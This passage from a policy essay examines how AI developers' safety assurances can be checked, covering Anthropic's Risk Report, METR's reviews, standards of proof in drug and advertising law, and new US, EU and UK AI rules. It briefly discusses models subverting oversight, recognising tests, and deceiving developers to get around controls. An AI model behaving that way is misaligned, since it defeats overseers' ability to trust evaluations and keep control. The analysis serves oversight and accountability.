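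Those facts could support a sub-claim about containment, but "We've introduced safety cases" describes only a process. A committee could ask for the current case's main claim, the dissent report and the training team's reply. According to thezvi, Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will examine two claims that such a case would need: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

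Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how this would be enforced. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code, so unless that changes, they could not tell when a demonstration was due.

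### Anthropic's Risk Report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is the closest thing to a published safety case from a frontier developer. It makes eight numbered claims, divides some into sub-claims, and lists limitations that could undermine them. One claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Writing this down is useful because a critic who thinks of a danger Anthropic missed knows which claim it refutes.

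The third claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. This means, roughly, a serious hidden tendency to act against people's intentions that affects most of what a model does. Anthropic supports the claim with four sub-claims:

| Source of evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
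| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Its alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely |

The overall conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of these. That can be justified if the four don't share a weakness. Suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of such misalignment at 20%, and each of the other three results is three times as probable without the misalignment as with it. The chance then falls to about 1% if the three results' errors are independent, but only to about 8% if a shared flaw makes the three together no more informative than one.

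Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would weaken the alignment assessment, and also the evidence from experience with earlier models if those models recognised tests too.

The claims give likelihoods in words, so two reviewers could agree on "somewhat unlikely" while one means 10% and the other 35%. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors in the reasoning. That review can't count as independent, because one of the models the report covers, Mythos 5, is a Claude model.

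Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. They could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from its claims, but had little means of checking those claims. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

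METR also had extensive private data for the section on automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is visible because Anthropic made separate claims about the risk and the threshold instead of a single statement that the models were safe.

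Readers can check much less of the evidence. On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. These are probably the redactions Liam Byrne raised with the Prime Minister.

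Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious reason, and METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have favoured a different one can't see that evidence.

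## Standards of proof: how much evidence to require, and from whom

A reader who could see everything Anthropic redacted would still have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to justify using the models. Legislators make a similar decision when they write rules for drugs, advertisements or AI, and they also have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

### Why the stakes matter

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge the evidence strong enough. That judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

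The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. This division of work makes sense for AI, since a developer can estimate a risk but has no special right to decide how much risk the public should bear.

But Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the same kind of judgement affects the probability itself. Pathologists who examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the doubtful growths risks a false alarm, and leaving them out risks missing a real danger. AI developers make similar choices when they grade a model's answers. If 10 of 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and another 30 are borderline, a developer can report a failure rate of 1% or 4%. A committee that receives only the rate can't tell how the developer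 treated the borderline answers.

In the simplest case, releasing a product is worthwhile only if:

**chance of harm × size of harm < benefit**

If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, the chance of harm has to be below 1 in 1,000. The table applies this to a product that, before testing, has an even chance of being unsafe and would certainly cause the harm if unsafe. Each test passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, and the tests' errors are independent.

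| Size of the harm | Chance must be below | Tests the product must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the benefit | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 100 times the benefit | 1 in 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 times the benefit | 1 in 1,000 | 4 |

In the last case, three passes would leave a chance of about 1 in 860, which is slightly too high. One pass is enough evidence to release the first product but far too little to release the last.

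Doubt about the probability doesn't relax the limit. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, someone who trusts them equally should act on the average, about 1 in 200. That is five times the limit for the product in the last row, even though one of the experts thinks the product is safe enough.

The limit also depends on whose losses count. If a company receives the whole benefit of a release but would bear only a hundredth of a harm 1,000 times as large as that benefit, it can expect to gain whenever the chance of harm is below 1 in 10. Even an honest calculation could lead it to take a risk 100 times greater than the public should accept, which is a good reason for somebody else to set the limit.

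### Medicines: proof before sale

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the maker, so a lack of evidence counts against the drug. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must refuse to approve a new drug if the company's reports do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe for the uses on its label. The agency must also refuse if the results "do not show that such drug is safe".

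In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress added a requirement for "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The law defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. Congress also stopped letting companies start selling a drug just because the FDA had not objected in time.

None of this requires certainty or the absence of harm. The FDA approves cancer drugs that badly injure some patients, because the untreated disease would probably harm them more. In practice it asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the labelled use, much like the formula above, but relies on expert judgement where exact figures are missing. The phrase "all methods reasonably applicable" also lets the standard rise as testing improves, without a new law.

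### Advertisements: a reasonable basis before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, doesn't approve products or most advertisements in advance. In its 1983 policy statement on substantiation, the FTC says that advertisers must "have a reasonable basis for advertising claims before they are disseminated". If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of evidence, such as laboratory tests, the advertiser must have at least that evidence. Otherwise, the amount required depends on factors such as the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a true one and the cost of obtaining the evidence. For claims about health and safety, the FTC usually expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

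An unsupported claim breaks this rule even if it is true. A heater maker who advertises, without testing, that his heater won't ignite laundry is at fault even if no heater ever does. But he doesn't have to send his evidence to anyone before he sells the heater. To enforce the rule, the FTC has to notice the claim, ask for the evidence and bring a case. He can also avoid needing evidence by saying nothing about laundry, whereas a drug maker who says nothing about safety can't sell the drug.

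### When "safe" is only praise

American courts call vague praise puffery and generally don't treat it as a false statement, because they think a reasonable person wouldn't rely on it. A claim is more likely to count as fact if it is measurable or describes a particular product.

Two decisions of the same federal appeals court illustrate the difference. In 1973 it upheld an FTC order against the tyre maker Firestone, whose advertisements said that buyers would get a safe tyre no matter how little they paid. The FTC had read this as a claim that every tyre was free of defects. In 2004 the court rejected a suit by Ford shareholders over the company's Explorer vehicles, which had Firestone tyres. It treated Ford's general statements about its commitment to quality and safety as puffery. But a judge let shareholders proceed with a suit against the mining company Massey Energy after an explosion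 killed 29 miners in 2010. Massey had supported its safety statements with an injury rate that the shareholders said was false.

These rules give companies a reason to be vague. A heater maker who says safety is his first priority risks less in court than one who promises at most one fire per 100,000 heaters, although the second tells buyers much more. OpenAI's reply to New York's council, "What matters is the commitment to safety", would probably count as puffery too.

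A jury can punish a company for false assurances. New Mexico sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023 under its Unfair Practices Act. The Act prohibits misleading statements about goods and services and allows fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). The state argued that Meta had called its platforms safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts. In March 2026 the jury found Meta liable. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) counts 75,000 violations, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million. A judge later ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair harm to young people's mental health and to carry out five years of supervised reforms.

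That account comes from the side that won. The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* reports that the jury also found Meta had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, so the penalty doesn't show how much Meta would have had to pay for the false statements alone. Meta said it would appeal and added, "We work hard to keep people safe on our platforms". A state would find that claim about effort harder to disprove than a claim that the platforms are safe. New Mexico could use the employees' warnings to punish Meta after the harm had happened, but parents had needed that information years earlier.

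### The AI rules as they stand

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, and the European Union has rules for general-purpose models. Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and British MPs have proposed a regulator with legal powers. The table compares these with the older rules.

| Rule | Who must show what, and to whom | When | If they fail |
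|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | The maker shows the FDA that the drug is safe and works | Before sale | It can't sell the drug |
| FTC rule | The advertiser has a reasonable basis, and shows it to the FTC if asked | Before the claim | The FTC can order it to stop |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk, with summaries of their assessments | By the day of release | Up to $1 million per violation |
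| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports to the state within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days | By the day of release, and after an incident | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Much the same as New York, plus an auditor's report to the state and a redacted copy for the public | Every year | As in New York |
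| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks, and document this for the European Commission | Before release and afterwards | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor | No legal deadline | No legal penalty |
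| Proposed British regulator | Developers of high-risk systems substantiate their safety claims to it and to independent evaluators | During development, before release and after major changes | It could pause training, block a release or suspend a service |

California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published on Public.Law, prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about that risk or how they manage it. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published frameworks.

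The California clause exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an executive whose company skipped an obvious test can't rely on sincerity alone. But the state first has to show that the statement was false or misleading. The FTC's rule is stricter because it makes a claim unlawful if the company had no evidence for it. The California clause also doesn't cover an assurance that a chatbot is safe for children, unless the assurance concerns a catastrophe.

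Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. New Mexico won $375 million under an ordinary consumer law because the jury counted so many violations.

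A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected in a comment that developers may avoid talking about catastrophic risk because anything they say might count as misleading. This is somewhat plausible for interviews and blog posts. But the law requires large developers to publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments, so they can't stay completely silent, though they can still write both in vague terms.

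The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The version that replaced it in March 2026 has no such ban. A developer can therefore publish an honest assessment that its model is dangerous, follow its own framework and release the model without breaking the Act.

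The 72-hour reporting limit is useful, but it starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. In the Medicare case, a similar rule would have started the clock only in August, when OpenAI discovered the breach, and OpenAI might not have had to report it at all. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are also confidential, though from 2028 the public will see an annual summary that doesn't name the companies.

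Illinois's SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0, is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and explain each failure. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Auditors will see unredacted material, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and auditors' pay may not depend on the results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

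The developer still hires the auditor, however. Auditors in Gujarat were lenient even without a fee that depended on the result, because they wanted to be hired again. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor mainly verifies compliance, which is little help against a hazard the developer's own framework leaves out.

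The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since August 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept and to explain to the Commission why a model stays within that limit. The company still chooses the limit, but it must put it in writing for the Commission, which can demand access to the model.

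On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. Signing it is therefore little evidence of safety, but the auditors' reports could be much better evidence if the companies publish them.

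**Britain.** The Commons committee that questioned the companies wants ministers to set limits, using technical evidence from the AI Security Institute, and its proposed regulator to enforce them. Developers would have to substantiate their safety claims, as advertisers must for the FTC. The regulator could also require independent verification and prohibit a release, which makes the proposal closer to drug law. SCL adds that a material change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The duties would apply to "designated" high-risk systems, so someone would have to identify those systems before much of the evidence about them exists.

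Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also suggested that companies might need approval before they release high-risk AI, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The government has not gone that far. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation, which they can decline.

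### What demanding proof can cost

None of the rules in the table requires proof that a product is completely safe. Such proof is impossible, as opponents of strict standards often say. A stronger objection is that strict standards cause delay, and people may die while they wait for a useful drug, or for a medicine that an AI model could have helped to discover.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 drug law and about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that the law had saved patients little money on useless drugs while depriving them of good ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

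Other economists disputed how he had measured the law's benefits. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the productivity of drug research had also fallen, but by less. The law therefore probably caused part of the American decline, but not all of it. Companies had also sold many drugs they could not show to work. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products from before the 1962 law and found 1,051 ineffective.

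Peltzman's result is also not direct evidence about safety requirements, because the 1962 law mainly added a requirement to prove that a drug works. Companies already had to submit evidence of safety, and Kelsey used that older rule to keep thalidomide off the American market.

Some delays come from the queue for a decision rather than from the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster reviews that resulted saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000. An understaffed AI regulator could do a lot of damage even with a sensible standard.

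A regulator also has to know when to stop asking for tests. Suppose one more test would delay a model's release by three months, cost £100 million in lost benefits, and catch nine in ten dangerous models. If the model has a 1% chance of causing £20 billion of harm, the test prevents an expected £180 million of harm and is worth the delay. If earlier tests have already reduced the chance to 0.1%, the test prevents an expected £18 million of harm, and the company should release the model without it.

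AI testing is still immature, which is another reason for caution about fixed rules. California's bill originally postponed audits until 2030 so that an industry of auditors could develop, and legislators later dropped the requirement. If they had written the biology tests of 2023 into law, developers might still be running tests that their models nearly always pass. A law can reduce this problem by specifying the question that tests must answer and letting the methods change. The 1938 drug standard has lasted because it requires testing by "all methods reasonably applicable" without listing them.

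If the tests can't yet settle a question, someone still has to bear the risk of a mistake. A company that delays a release can usually go ahead later, but it may not be able to undo a harmful one. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can limit the harm by switching it off, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The same test results could therefore justify selling access to a model but not publishing its weights.

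The company is also better placed to produce the evidence, because it has the model, the logs and the engineers. The American government's centre for testing AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If the centre had to prove that each new model was dangerous, most models would probably reach the market before it finished. Business Standard reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory testing standards and independent assessments. That request makes it harder to argue that such requirements are impossible to meet, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's models are safe.

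The best compromise is to put the burden of proof on the developer and require more evidence when the potential harm is greater. The developer of a photo-editing tool might need only a reasonable basis for its safety claims. If a model could plausibly help someone kill thousands of people, the developer should have to convince an outside body that the model is safe before releasing it, and that body should have a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

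### What an assurance has to state

A company can meet any of these standards only if somebody can compare what it says with evidence. For that, its assurance should state:

- **The product:** which version, with which safeguards switched on, and whether the claim covers use inside the company.
- **The safety claim:** the harm, the use (including foreseeable misuse), the highest rate, the period and the comparison, and who decided that this rate was acceptable.
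- **The evidence:** what the company had tested by the date of the claim, how it counted doubtful results, which tests failed and how uncertain the figure is.
- **The outside check:** who has examined the evidence, who chose and paid them, and what they were not allowed to see or publish.
- **The way back:** how the company would learn that the claim was false, whom it would tell and how soon, and whether it could still withdraw the product.
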